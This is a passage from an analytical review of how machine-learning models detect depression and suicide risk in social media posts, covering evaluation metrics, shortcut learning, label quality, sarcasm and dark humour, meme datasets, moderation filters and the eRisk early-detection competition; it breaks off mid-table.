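The last row is the fairest comparison, because the network seems to have classified single posts, each labelled according to its writer. The researchers' samples total 295,057, almost exactly the number of posts in the training set. On this comparison, the network improves the result from 89.5% to 96.71%, removing about two thirds of the errors.

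Thekkekara and colleagues recommend a measure that gives the constant answer no credit, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of cases the program flags, and TN is the number of non-cases it does not flag. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of missed cases. The MCC is 1 when every answer is right, −1 when every answer is wrong, and about 0 when the answers have no connection with the labels. If a program flags nothing, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which researchers conventionally count as 0. In the invented test set of 1,000 posts, where the program flagged 80 of 100 cases and 90 of 900 non-cases, accuracy was 89% but the MCC was 0.56.

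On eRisk 2017, the hybrid network's MCC was 0.77. Bhuiyan and colleagues did not calculate an MCC, but their precision and recall imply about 0.89, even though their accuracy was lower. MCC and accuracy can also rank two networks differently on the same data. Adding a BiLSTM to Thekkekara and colleagues' convolutional network raised accuracy from 95.41% to 95.47% but lowered MCC from 0.74 to 0.72.

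The paper does not give the recall, which is the share of depressed users' posts that the network found. A clinic would want to know this first. If the researchers calculated the AUC of 0.85 from yes-or-no answers, as the other figures suggest, the recall was only about 70%.

The researchers write that they split the data by person, so that nobody's posts would appear in both the training and the test set. But the test set holds exactly 20% of the posts, and because some people post far more than others, a split by person would produce that figure only by luck. If the same people were in both sets, the network could have gained accuracy by recognising a writer's favourite topics.

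### Telling two forums apart

The Reddit collection takes its suicidal posts from SuicideWatch and, according to Bhuiyan and colleagues, its non-suicidal posts from r/teenagers, where young people chat about school, games, crushes and other everyday topics. A program could therefore score well on any measure by responding to talk of homework, jokes or the writer's age, without picking up anything about suicidal thoughts.

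Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model can use any difference between the two groups that lowers its training loss, even one unrelated to suicide risk. The test set comes from the same two forums, so testing on it can't reveal the shortcut. To find it, researchers would need non-suicidal posts from people who are sad, ill, lonely or bereaved, whom a clinician would find hard to tell apart from suicidal people.

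Researchers describe the collection's contents differently. Novitasari and colleagues disagree with Bhuiyan and colleagues about the posts from the depression forum, and Aldhyani and colleagues write that all 232,074 posts, including the non-suicidal half, came from SuicideWatch. Yet the three groups' hybrid networks scored within a percentage point of one another. The score evidently depends on the labels in the file, regardless of how the researchers interpret them.

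Shing and colleagues' specialists judged 36 SuicideWatch users, 15% of the sample, to be at no risk. A network that reproduced the forum labels perfectly would still count all 36 as suicidal. These figures are for people, not posts, but they suggest that the share of wrong labels may be higher than the 5% or 6% of labels that the networks fail to reproduce.

Researchers can make it harder for models to use shortcuts, as Yates and colleagues did with their matched controls and deleted posts. SMHD, another Reddit collection, also excludes content about mental health to reduce topical bias, according to *MATCHA* (2026), which introduces a Chinese dataset covering several disorders. Scores are much lower on material of this kind. Thekkekara and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Cong and colleagues combined XGBoost with a BiLSTM and attention and reached a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.53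 and an F1 of 0.60 on Yates and colleagues' data. Part of the drop comes from having about twelve controls for every case, but the data also lacked the easy clues.

Models can learn shortcuts from the annotators' wording as well as from the forum. AlSaad, Alshakhs and Thomas (2026), in *Depression subtype classification from social media posts*, tested 14 models on 14,983 tweets, each labelled as one of five types of depression or as none. Nine transformers trained on these labels had average F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.96, although the largest was about eight times the size of the smallest. Five small general-purpose language models given one example of each type scored between 0.73 and 0.77.

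The trained models' scores are suspiciously high. Diagnosing bipolar depression, one of the types, depends on whether the person has ever had an episode of mania. A single tweet rarely reveals this, so a clinician could not reliably identify the type from one. A model that can is probably responding to the words that led annotators to choose one label over another. AlSaad and colleagues raise this possibility, and describe the labels as stand-ins for how people write about each type.

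### What a ranking of words can show

Bhuiyan and colleagues tried to look inside their network with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a prediction among the words that led to it. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who contributed different amounts. The contribution of word i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

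Here n is the number of words, S is any group of words that excludes word i, |S| is the size of that group, and f is the network's score when it receives only the words in brackets. The formula adds word i to every such group and averages the changes in the score.

In an invented example, a post contains two words, "tired" and "school". The network gives a score of 0.50 with neither word, 0.80 with "tired" alone, 0.20 with "school" alone, and 0.60 with both. Adding "tired" raises the score by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.40 if "school" is already there, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.35. The value for "school", calculated the same way, is −0.25. The two values add up to the change from 0.50 to 0.60. A long post has too many combinations of words to test them all, so the software uses a sample.

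In Bhuiyan and colleagues' SHAP ranking, the words that push hardest towards "suicidal" are "last", "bad" and "long". They take this as a sign that the network is transparent and that clinicians can trust it. But these are ordinary words with several possible sources. "Last" could come from "my last day" or "last year", and "long" might reflect lasting despair or the style of people who write at length. A SHAP value measures how much a word moves this network's score, not why the word is more common in one half of the collection. The ranking is therefore consistent with a network that detects suicidal thoughts, but also with one that detects which forum a post came from.

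The paper also does not explain how the researchers matched the network's inputs to the words in their chart. The inputs are 100 positions in a post, each holding a number that stands for a word, so without that explanation readers cannot check that "last" is the word the network responded to.

SHAP would still help catch a bad shortcut. If "homework" or "minecraft" led the list of words that lower the score, a researcher would know to change the non-suicidal posts. Bhuiyan and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP values are statistical patterns rather than clinical insights, and that practitioners could mistake one for the other. They had no clinicians check the explanations.

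### Tables that compare accuracies

Papers in this field usually end with a table in which the new model ranks first. Bhuiyan and colleagues compare their 94.29% with five earlier results, from 77.30% to 93.80%, and conclude that their model is superior. The five results come from different material. One of them, listed at 93%, appears from its title to be a study of university students in the Middle East and North Africa. The table also omits the most relevant comparison, Aldhyani and colleagues' network, which used the same 232,074 posts and scored slightly higher. Bhuiyan and colleagues describe that network in their introduction.

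Scores depend heavily on the dataset. Woldegiorgis and colleagues' summary of earlier work includes a study that tested transformer models on three collections of texts and obtained F1 scores of 0.97, 0.75 and 0.68. That 29-point range is far larger than the difference between a good method and a mediocre one, so a ranking across datasets mostly shows which methods were tested on the easiest posts. The same summary lists an accuracy of 99.99% for a method that turns Reddit posts into pictures and passes them to image-recognition networks. Shing and colleagues' specialists did not agree with one another nearly that well. A score so high is a reason to look for duplicated posts or some other leak between the training and test sets.

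A table like this can be informative if all the models use the same posts, labels and train-test split, and if it includes a simple model and a baseline that gives every post the same label. Aldhyani and colleagues' comparison with XGBoost comes close to meeting these conditions, although the two models received the input in different forms.

### Moving to other people and platforms

The most direct way to find out what a model has learned is to test it on people outside its dataset. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues did this for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019). They trained the same kinds of simple classifier on four sets of labels, then tested them all on 29 people whom clinicians had assessed (20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers).

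| Who counted as a case in training | Cases and controls | Accuracy on similar data | AUC on similar data | Accuracy on the 29 people | AUC on the 29 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a schizophrenia charity on Twitter | 861 and 539 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| People who reported a diagnosis on Twitter | 412 and 345 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| The same, after psychiatrists had checked the reports | 153 and 107 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
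| Diagnosed patients | 68 and 46 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model with the best score on its own kind of data did worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 means it usually ranked a healthy person above a patient. All three models trained on proxy labels did worse than always answering "patient", which would have been right for 20 of the 29 people, or 69%.

The words the charity-follower model relied on help explain the failure. Among the strongest signs of schizophrenia were "mental health", "help", "illness" and "thanks". Campaigners, carers and professionals write this way, and a charity has many of them among its followers. The model wrongly flagged a healthy person who had joked that they were mentally ill because they used their phone in day mode. It missed a patient who swore a lot, because swearing was a sign of the control group in its training data.

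The test included only 29 people, so each person accounts for more than three percentage points, and the improvement from 0.48 to 0.55 amounts to two people. The proxy labels came from Twitter, whereas 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook, so some of the drop may be due to the change of platform. The classifiers used word counts and categories rather than hybrid networks, but a hybrid network trained on the same labels could also have learned to treat campaigners' vocabulary as a symptom.

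In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression classifiers on one platform and found that they performed substantially worse on others. They also found several confounding factors, which are differences between the depressed and comparison groups that have nothing to do with illness. These can lead researchers to overestimate how well a model works.

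Changing platforms does not always reduce accuracy this much. *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (2022) compared the Facebook posts and text messages of the same people. They shared more opinions on Facebook and more small talk by text, but models trained on Facebook gave similar estimates of their mental health from either source. Since only the platform changed, this suggests that much of the loss in other studies comes from changing the people and the way researchers label them.

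*MATCHA* compared its Chinese posts with a Twitter collection and found that the mix of symptoms in people's posts differed more between the two platforms than within each. *Then and Now* (2022) questions labeling years of someone's posts as depressed based on one self-reported diagnosis, since depression can come and go. A model trained on those labels learns to count posts from healthy periods as depressed.

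### Labels that do not come from the text

In Tang and colleagues' review, researchers could rarely check their models against a clinical finding. Human annotators supplied 76.5% of the labels, questionnaires 10.3%, clinical assessments or medical records 7.4%, and people's own announcements 5.9%. The pooled correlation between predictions and labels was about 0.80, which is very high for research on human behaviour, but it varied with the task. It averaged 0.75 for yes-or-no judgements of single posts and was lower for the two tasks clinicians most need, at 0.53 for yes-or-no judgements of people and 0.25 for estimates of how severe a person's depression was.

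Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues excluded studies based only on social media from their review, *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, partly because of circularity. If annotators decide from a post that its writer is depressed, and a program predicts that decision from the same post, the program only has to imitate the annotators. The review included studies in which a questionnaire or a clinician had established depression independently of the text. Most of these used language from interviews, therapy sessions or answers to set questions.

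Pooled accuracy in those studies was 80%. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, was 71%, and a program that gave everyone the same answer would get 50%. Accuracy can be misleading when few of the people studied have depression. De Hond's 2024 study, included in the review, reported an accuracy of 92.5% on emails from 4,070 cancer patients, but only 127 of the patients had depression, and the program found 13% of them. A program that answered "not depressed" for every patient would have been 96.9% accurate.

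These figures give a more realistic idea of how well a person's words predict an independent diagnosis. But interview transcripts differ from posts, so the figures don't prove that the 94% on Reddit would fall to 71% in a clinic.

Forum labels are still very practical for training, because neural networks need many examples. Bhuiyan and colleagues used them to label 232,074 posts with almost no effort, while Shing and colleagues' four specialists read the posts of 245 people. With that many posts, a network can learn a good deal about how people write when they are in distress, even if some of the labels are wrong. But using the same labels to test the model is a problem. Researchers could train on forum posts and save the scarce clinical labels for testing, which takes far fewer people. Tang and colleagues similarly propose comparing a model's estimates with people's scores on the PHQ, the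 family of questionnaires that includes the PHQ-9, checking whether the estimates stay stable over time, and measuring how often the model agrees with clinicians.

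## Why do sarcasm and dark humour mislead the models?

A network trained on forum labels learns which words go with which forum. This works as long as people in distress use distressed words and everyone else uses ordinary ones. But people often talk about dying over a small embarrassment, or describe real misery as if it were good news.

### Sarcasm, irony, exaggeration and jokes about oneself

Sarcasm means saying the opposite of what one thinks, usually to insult, irritate or amuse someone. *Computational Sarcasm Analysis on Social Media* (Kader, Nujat and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a negative sentiment under a positive surface. Irony, strictly speaking, is an outcome that runs against expectations, and it needs no target, whereas sarcasm usually mocks somebody. Many of the studies in the review do not separate the two, because even experts find them hard to tell apart.

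Sarcasm often relies on hyperbole, which is deliberate exaggeration, and on knowledge of the world that the text leaves out (Farabi, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Multimodal Sarcasm Detection*). Self-deprecating humour is joking at the writer's own expense. Psychologists call the excessive form self-defeating humour, in which people run themselves down to amuse others and gain their approval (Dionigi, Duradoni and Vagnoli, 2023, *Understanding the Association Between Humor and Emotional Distress*). In everyday speech, hyperbole, sarcasm and self-deprecating humour all count as dark humour when the subject is death, illness or despair.

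| Type | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm | "The bus left early. Thank you, driver, exactly what today needed." |
| Irony | "My meditation app crashed and I screamed at it." |
| Hyperbole | "This queue has taken ten years off my life." |
| Self-deprecating humour | "I'd be the life of the party if anyone invited me." |

Kader and colleagues cite a model of sarcasm with six parts: a speaker, a listener, a context, the words, their literal meaning and their intended meaning. A program that classifies single posts receives only the words. Human readers can misread sarcasm too. One group in the review proposed treating intended and perceived sarcasm as separate phenomena after a detector did poorly on posts labelled by outsiders, who may have misunderstood the writers.

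### A joke flagged and a warning missed

Humour causes two opposite errors. The first is flagging a joke as a sign of risk, which lowers specificity and precision. People tend to notice this error because a moderator opens the post and finds it harmless, or the writer complains.

The program can also mistake real distress for cheerfulness because the writer phrased it as a joke. This lowers recall and is much harder to discover than a false alarm, since nobody rechecks the posts the program didn't flag. Fixing one error can make the other worse. If a program treated every laughing emoji as a sign of safety, it would flag fewer jokes but miss more of the people who laugh at their own despair.

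### Two posts on their way through a hybrid network

Both posts below are invented. The first is a joke about a small humiliation and ends with two laughing emoji. The second is bleak and ends with a party popper. The stems are what remains of each post after removing the words on the NLTK stop-word list and applying a standard stemmer.

| | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| As written | "Just waved back at someone who wasn't waving at me. I want to die" | "Happy to report nobody will have to put up with me much longer. Big WIN for everyone!!" |
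| After cleaning | wave, back, someon, wasnt, wave, want, die | happi, report, nobodi, put, much, longer, big, win, everyon |

Cleaning the text removes most of the cues to sarcasm and dark humour. The steps that Bhuiyan and colleagues use strip the emoji from both posts. The first post loses its laughter but keeps "want" and "die". The second also loses the capitals and exclamation marks that make its cheerfulness sound forced, and the stop-word list then removes "me" and two of the three words in "put up with". Its remaining stems could come from someone announcing a prize.

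The NLTK stop-word list also includes "not", so "I'm joking" and "I'm not joking" both become "im joke", and later layers can't distinguish them. Bhuiyan and colleagues may have used a different list.

The 2,000-word vocabulary probably also excludes much of the slang that people use to signal a joke, and most coded words. For example, some people write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "dead" to get past platforms' filters. The posts in Bhuiyan and colleagues' dataset end in January 2021, so their network would almost certainly skip that word.

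The convolutional layer then detects short phrases, whatever their tone. If a filter detects "want die" and gives little weight to the words before it, its output will be nearly the same for the joke as for a plain statement of despair, and max-pooling will probably keep that value. In the second post, the filters detect "happi" and "big win".

The BiLSTM and attention layers could correct the first error, because they process the rest of the post, and nothing in "wave back someon" sounds desperate. If the training set contained many posts that combined "want die" with an anecdote like this one, all labelled non-suicidal, the network could learn to discount the phrase. The posts from r/teenagers probably include jokes of this kind. But the network could lower its loss just as well by recognising that forum's usual topics, because joking and serious posts there get the same label.

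The second post is harder to classify correctly because it has no phrase left for the attention layer to emphasise. If the final layer's total came to 1.6 for the first post and −1.4 for the second, the scores would be 0.83 and 0.20, so the network would flag the first post, a joke, and miss the second, a warning.

### Labels that ignore tone

Better model layers would not help much if the training labels ignored tone. Nadeem, Naveed and colleagues (2022), in *Depression Detection Based on Hybrid Deep Learning SSCL Framework Using Self-Attention Mechanism*, started with about 31,000 tweets labelled by keywords such as "depressed". They drew up new criteria with a mental health practitioner and relabelled the tweets by hand. They found 930 tweets wrongly marked as depressed, including a joke about getting so good at something that "you cured your depression", and only 39 wrongly marked as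 not depressed.

Simple classifiers reproduced the keyword labels with up to 99.8% accuracy. On a small set of new tweets that included indirect statements of depression, the best classifier trained on the keyword labels reached 76.4%, and the best trained on the corrected labels reached 82.3%. Nearly all the accuracies on the new tweets are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that the set held 17 tweets and that the improvement was one more tweet classified correctly. Correcting the labels was sensible, but this test is too small to show how much it helped.

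### A collection of suicide memes

Few datasets record both how serious a post is and whether it is joking. Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026), in *FigSIM*, built one from memes, which usually combine a stock picture with a caption. They took images posted between April 2018 and December 2022 in a Reddit forum for memes about suicide, removed near-duplicates and text that software could not read, and drew a random sample. The final dataset has 1,049 memes, which annotators labelled in five ways:

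| Category | Labels |
|---|---|
| Figurative language | metaphor; pun or double meaning; irony or sarcasm; none |
| Severity | none; wish to be dead; ideation; planning; attempt; death |
| Related content | stylised or realistic depiction of a method or place; protective factors; harmful factors; description of someone else |
| Form | text alone; picture alone; both needed |
| Background knowledge | needed; not needed |

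The severity labels follow the C-SSRS clinical scale, with an extra label for a death. Chen and colleagues developed the scheme in two pilot rounds with four annotators, one of them a registered psychologist who specialises in youth suicide prevention. In the main round, one annotator from psychology and one from computing labelled each meme independently, and a third person settled disagreements.

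To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of memes on which the two annotators agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. They agreed on the severity of 72% of the memes, and kappa was 0.65, which implies a chance agreement of 20%. They agreed on whether a meme needed background knowledge 92% of the time, but kappa was only 0.58. Most memes needed none, so two people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 81% of them.

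Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.56 for figurative language overall and lowest, at 0.52, for irony and sarcasm. The annotators agreed more on how serious a meme was than on whether it was ironic. A model trained to detect tone from such labels also learns the annotators' disagreements.

Irony or sarcasm appeared in 833 of the memes (79%), and only 146 had no figurative language. In 90% of the memes, a reader needed both the words and the picture to understand the message, so a hybrid network that works only on text would miss part of it.

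Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 208 memes. They report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one:

| Best model of each kind | Figurative language | Severity | Related content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the words alone | 54.1% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Trained on the pictures alone | 55.5% | 26.8% | 32.4% |
| General-purpose model given both | 70.2% | 71.6% | 58.5% |

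The general-purpose models in the last row were Claude Sonnet 4.5 for figurative language and Gemini 3 Pro for the other two tasks, both released in 2025. They worked from written instructions, and Gemini also received six examples for the severity task. The models in the first two rows learned from only 633 memes, so some of the gap comes from the shortage of training data. M3H, another group's model for mental health memes, adds signals for figurative language and common sense. It reached 61.5% on severity, well above the text models but about ten points below Gemini.

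Claude's F1 for irony was slightly lower than that of a program that answered "irony" every time. Claude scored 86.7%, its best result on the three labels. But 169 of the 208 test memes were ironic, so the program would have had a precision of 81%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 89.7%. Claude's advantage came from the rarer labels, with F1 scores of 65.9% for metaphors and 58.0% for puns.

### Severity hidden by a figure of speech

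Gemini tended to rate the mildest memes too high and the most serious ones too low. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a wrong rating at either end of a scale can only be closer to the middle. Underrating serious memes is still more worrying than overrating mild ones.

Figurative language seemed to make it worse. Chen and colleagues counted how often Gemini put severity too low, in a group of 55 memes that appear to be the ones it got wrong:

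| Type of figurative language | Rated too low when present | Rated too low when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Irony or sarcasm | 29 of 48 | 3 of 7 |
| Metaphor | 5 of 6 | 27 of 49 |
| Pun or double meaning | 4 of 6 | 28 of 49 |

The results in all three rows point in the same direction, but the groups of six and seven memes are far too small to support a conclusion, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples is more informative. The annotators labelled a meme "planning" because its maker had referred to a specific method through an ironic metaphor. The model correctly identified both the irony and the metaphor but still chose the milder label "ideation". Recognising a figure of speech is a separate skill from judging how serious its meaning is, so a program that detects sarcasm well may still misjudge the risk.

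Chen and colleagues also conclude that models do worse when a meme requires background knowledge. This holds for figurative language, where the best model got 16 of 26 such memes wrong, but not for severity, where the best model got five of the 26 wrong, a lower error rate than on the whole test set.

The severity labels describe what a meme expresses, and Chen and colleagues warn that they are not clinical judgements. The annotators assumed that each meme was an indirect statement about its maker unless it indicated otherwise. But someone who shares a grim meme may be suicidal, coping with an old crisis, or just amused by it.

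### What moderation filters do with the memes

Social media companies use automatic filters to find harmful content, and Chen and colleagues ran three available ones on the same memes: Azure AI Content Safety from Microsoft, Llama Guard 3 from Meta and OpenAI's moderation model. The table gives the share of memes that each filter flagged for suicide or self-harm:

| Severity according to annotators | Azure | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
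|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Wish to be dead | 27.1% | 31.2% | 24.3% |
| Ideation | 61.9% | 38.6% | 47.5% |
| Planning | 56.0% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| Attempt | 66.1% | 42.8% | 57.5% |
| Death | 63.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Chen and colleagues write that the share of flagged memes rises with severity for all three filters. This trend holds overall, but not at every level. Azure flagged memes about planning less often than memes about ideation, and Llama Guard flagged memes about a death roughly as often as memes with no suicidal content. The death category has only 30 memes, so its rates are rough estimates.

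Both errors appear in the table, where the filters flagged 14% to 30% of the memes in which the annotators saw no suicidal thoughts and left roughly half of the memes about planning suicide unflagged. Azure tended to give figurative memes lower self-harm scores than literal memes of the same severity. Nobody labelled which memes were harmful, so it's impossible to say how many of these decisions were mistakes. Some viewers find such memes comforting and others distressing. A platform that removes content and a service that looks for people at risk would also want different things from a filter.

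### Do depressed people use more sarcasm?

If depressed people were more sarcastic than others, sarcasm would be a clue to depression, and some researchers already use it as one. Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, included the output of a sarcasm detector among 82 measures of patients' speech. They justify this mainly by citing Dionigi and colleagues, and their detector is right only about 70% of the time.

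The evidence they cite is weak. Dionigi and colleagues surveyed 686 Italian adults about their sense of humour and their symptoms. They report in the abstract that sarcasm was positively related to depression, but the correlation was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences in depression between people. It fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for age and gender. The correlations for irony (0.16) and cynicism (0.17) were also small. People with a benevolent sense of humour reported slightly less depression.

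The definitions explain some of this. The questionnaire treats sarcasm as criticising others and showing contempt for them, and the second invented post does neither. It is closer to irony or to self-defeating humour, which has a clearer link to depression. According to *Do humour styles moderate the association between hopelessness and suicide ideation?*, earlier research found that people who use more self-defeating humour have more symptoms of depression and anxiety and lower self-esteem.

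Rothermich and Ogunlana (2021), in *Change in humor and sarcasm use based on anxiety and depression*, found that adults with symptoms of depression used more humour and sarcasm during the COVID-19 pandemic, possibly to cope. The findings are based on self-reports, not posts, so they do not show that a sarcastic post is more likely than a plain one to come from a depressed person. At most, they are a reason not to treat a joke as evidence of good health.

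### A sarcasm signal

One remedy is to give the classifier a separate estimate of how sarcastic a post is. Yadav, Sain and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Assessing the Severity of Health States based on Social Media Posts*, using health forum posts about depression, anxiety, asthma and allergies. Their program sorted 5,621 posts by whether the writer had recovered, had the condition, was getting worse or mentioned no condition, and another 2,734 posts by how well a medication had worked.

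The researchers passed each post through BERT and, in parallel, through a sarcasm-detection network made of convolutional layers followed by an LSTM. They combined the two results with similar signals for emotion, personality and sentiment. One writer posted, "Lol I'm just a big ball of anxiety fun." Without the sarcasm signal, the program classified this writer as recovered, perhaps because of the cheerful words, but with the signal it correctly classified the writer as having an existing condition.

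The signal mattered less over the whole collection, where removing it lowered the F1 score by 0.35 points for conditions, from 77.45 to 77.10, and by 2.75 points for medications. Yadav and colleagues suggest this is because people use figurative language differently on medical forums than in the general text the detector was trained on. Sarcasm may also be rare in the collection. If only a few posts in a hundred are sarcastic, even a perfect signal would barely change the average score. Scoring the sarcastic posts separately would be a better test, but the researchers did not do that.

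Sarcasm detectors also learn shortcuts. Researchers often build training sets by collecting posts with hashtags such as #sarcasm, because the writers have already labelled them. Farabi and colleagues describe a widely used set of tweets with pictures in which other hashtags and emoji revealed which tweets were sarcastic. When another group removed these clues and corrected some of the labels, the accuracy of five detectors fell by 2.7 to 12.9 points. Sarcasm that a writer marks with a hashtag is also the easiest kind to recognise, and someone who hides despair in a joke is unlikely to add one.

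### Emoji as words

Emoji are often the only visible sign of tone, and most cleaning steps delete them. Thekkekara and Yongchareon (2025), in *An Attention-Based BERT–CNN–BiLSTM Model for Depression Detection from Emojis in Social Media*, replaced each emoji with its description, such as "crying face", so that BERT could process it as text. They used 25,051 Reddit posts containing emoji, including 2,329 from SuicideWatch. They report that accuracy rose from 95.23% without emoji to 97.12% with them, and F1 from 0.88 to 0.93.

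These figures are doubtful. The paper's counts of right and wrong answers give an accuracy of 94.9% and a precision of 66%, where the text reports 94.56%. A program that never flagged anyone would reach 90.7% accuracy. In the comparison with simpler networks, the convolutional network and the CNN-BiLSTM have exactly the accuracies that Thekkekara and Yongchareon had published for eRisk 2017, a different collection. Two datasets are very unlikely to produce identical results. Posts in the control group also contained about ten emoji on average, compared with 2.6 in the suicidal group, so a network could gain accuracy from the number of emoji, regardless of their meaning.

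Thekkekara and Yongchareon did not test sarcasm. In the first invented post, the laughing emoji would become "face with tears of joy", and the word "joy" might stop the network from flagging the joke. In the second, "party popper" would add another happy phrase to a post that already looks happy. Keeping emoji as words could therefore make the network less likely to flag jokes but more likely to miss distress in posts that look happy.

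### Sarcastic headlines

Nadeem and colleagues designed a hybrid network to catch indirect statements of depression, then tested the same design on sarcasm. It runs an LSTM, a convolutional layer, a GRU and self-attention in sequence. They applied it to 26,709 news headlines, of which 11,723 were sarcastic, and it classified 86.7% correctly, compared with 86.1% for an earlier hybrid network and 56% for always answering "not sarcastic".

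Headlines are a weak test of whether the network can handle sarcasm in posts about distress. The sarcastic ones came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and the others from HuffPost, a news site, so the network could succeed by learning each publication's style, just as a network trained on SuicideWatch and r/teenagers can succeed by telling the two forums apart. The Onion's writers also want strangers to get the joke from one line, whereas someone posting about their own life may be writing for friends who know what has happened that week.

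Classifying headlines also doesn't require judging the writer's state of mind, so even a perfect score would show only that the network can tell satire from news. To classify the second invented post correctly, it would also have to infer from "Big WIN for everyone" that the writer feels like a burden, and it could not learn that from the headlines.

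## What is lost when a post is read without its conversation?

Human readers can often tell a joke from a warning by looking at what surrounds it. Take an invented post:

> That's it, I'm out. Thanks for everything.

These could be the words of someone leaving a game or of someone saying goodbye for good. Four kinds of conversational context help to tell the two apart, and any one of them could change how the post reads:

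| Kind of context | A harmless case | A worrying case |
|---|---|---|
| The message being answered | "Who's staying for another round?" | "Have you talked to anyone since the funeral?" |
| The replies received | "Good game, same time Friday?" | "Please pick up your phone." |
| The writer's own history | The same line after every match for a year | Weeks of posts about being a burden |
| The norms of the community | A card-game forum where players sign off like this | A support forum where members take a sudden thank-you as a bad sign |

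The message being answered and the writer's history exist before the post, but the replies come later. The community's norms are unwritten, so a program could learn them only from many posts by other members.

### Identical posts, identical scores

A post-level hybrid network receives none of this. Researchers often write that its recurrent layer captures context, but they mean the neighbouring words in the same post. After the cleaning steps described earlier, the network would receive only four stems from the example, "that", "im", "thank" and "everyth". The cleaning removes "out" because it is on the NLTK stop-word list.

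The posts from the card player and the person saying goodbye therefore become the same grid of numbers and get the same score. More training can't separate them. If 30 of 1,000 posts with this wording were labelled suicidal, giving every post a score of 0.03 would produce the lowest training loss. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network would miss all 30 cases.

To do better, a program needs data that includes the conversations. The eRisk competition first supplied them in 2025.

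### Whole discussions in eRisk 2025

*Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes the new task. The test collection covers 909 Reddit users, 102 of them depressed and 807 controls. For each user, a server released one discussion thread at a time, in chronological order, with everyone's messages and a record of who replied to whom. After each thread, a program had to either raise an alert about the user, which it could not withdraw, or wait for the next thread. Twelve teams entered 50 runs, each a version of a team's program.

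The organisers' reason for the change is similar to the first row of the table above. A sentence that seems neutral may reveal hopelessness if it replies to a direct plea for support.

Teams trained on isolated posts from earlier editions of eRisk, written by 312 depressed users and about 2,800 others, and saw whole threads only in the test. Zi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HIT-SCIR@eRisk2025*, tried to fill this gap by having a language model, Phi-4, invent comments under each training post and then summarise them. In the test, their program received summaries of the real comments. The invented comments could teach the program to handle a post and a summary together, but they could not teach it that the same words mean different things after different questions, because Phi-4 wrote them from the post alone.

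### Measuring delay as well as accuracy

The competition scores programs on how soon they raise a correct alert. Its older measure is the early risk detection error, ERDE, which gives each user a cost and averages the costs over all users. Lower is better. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* sets out the costs:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Depressed user, no alert | 1 |
| Depressed user, alert after k threads | 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)) |
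| Control, alert | 0.1296 |
| Control, no alert | 0 |

Setting o to 5 or 50 gives ERDE5 and ERDE50. The value of o works almost like a deadline. With o at 50, a correct alert after 45 threads gets a penalty of 0.007, one after 50 gets 0.5, and one after 55 gets 0.993, nearly the same as no alert at all.

Parapar and colleagues count this abrupt rise among ERDE's weaknesses. Since 2019 the competition has also reported the latency-weighted F1 score, in which the penalty grows gradually:

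penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0078 × (k − 1)))

speed = 1 − the median penalty among correctly flagged users

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

An alert after the first thread has no penalty, and the penalty reaches 0.5 after about 142 threads.

Suppose a test has 20 users, four of them depressed. A program flags three of the four, after reading 3, 8 and 60 threads. It also flags two of the 16 controls.

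- ERDE50 is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.13) / 20 = 0.11.
- ERDE5 is (0.12 + 0.95 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.13) / 20 = 0.17.
- Precision is 0.60 and recall 0.75, so F1 is 0.67. The median alert comes after 8 threads, which gives a speed of 0.97 and a latency-weighted F1 of 0.65.

The alert after 60 threads counts as a missed case in ERDE50. The latency-weighted F1 would be the same if the alert had come after 600 threads, because the median delay would still be 8 threads.

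Small differences between ERDE scores also matter more than they seem to. In the 2025 test, a program that never raised an alert would have an ERDE50 of 0.11, and one that flagged everyone immediately scored 0.10. A useful program therefore has to score between 0 and 0.10.

Both measures count threads rather than days. The depressed users joined a new thread about every four days on average, so their eighth thread would come about a month after their first.

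### The best systems of 2025

Zi and colleagues' team, HIT-SCIR, came first. Second was ELiRF-UPV, the team of Casamayor, Ahuir and colleagues (2025), in *ELiRF-UPV at eRisk 2025*. The Lotu-Ixa team, which Larrayoz, Casillas and Pérez (2025), in *Leveraging Conversational Context and Semantic Relabeling for Early Depression Detection*, describe, raised the earliest useful alerts. The table gives the best run of six teams:

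| Team | Precision | Recall | F1 | ERDE50 | Median alert (threads) | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
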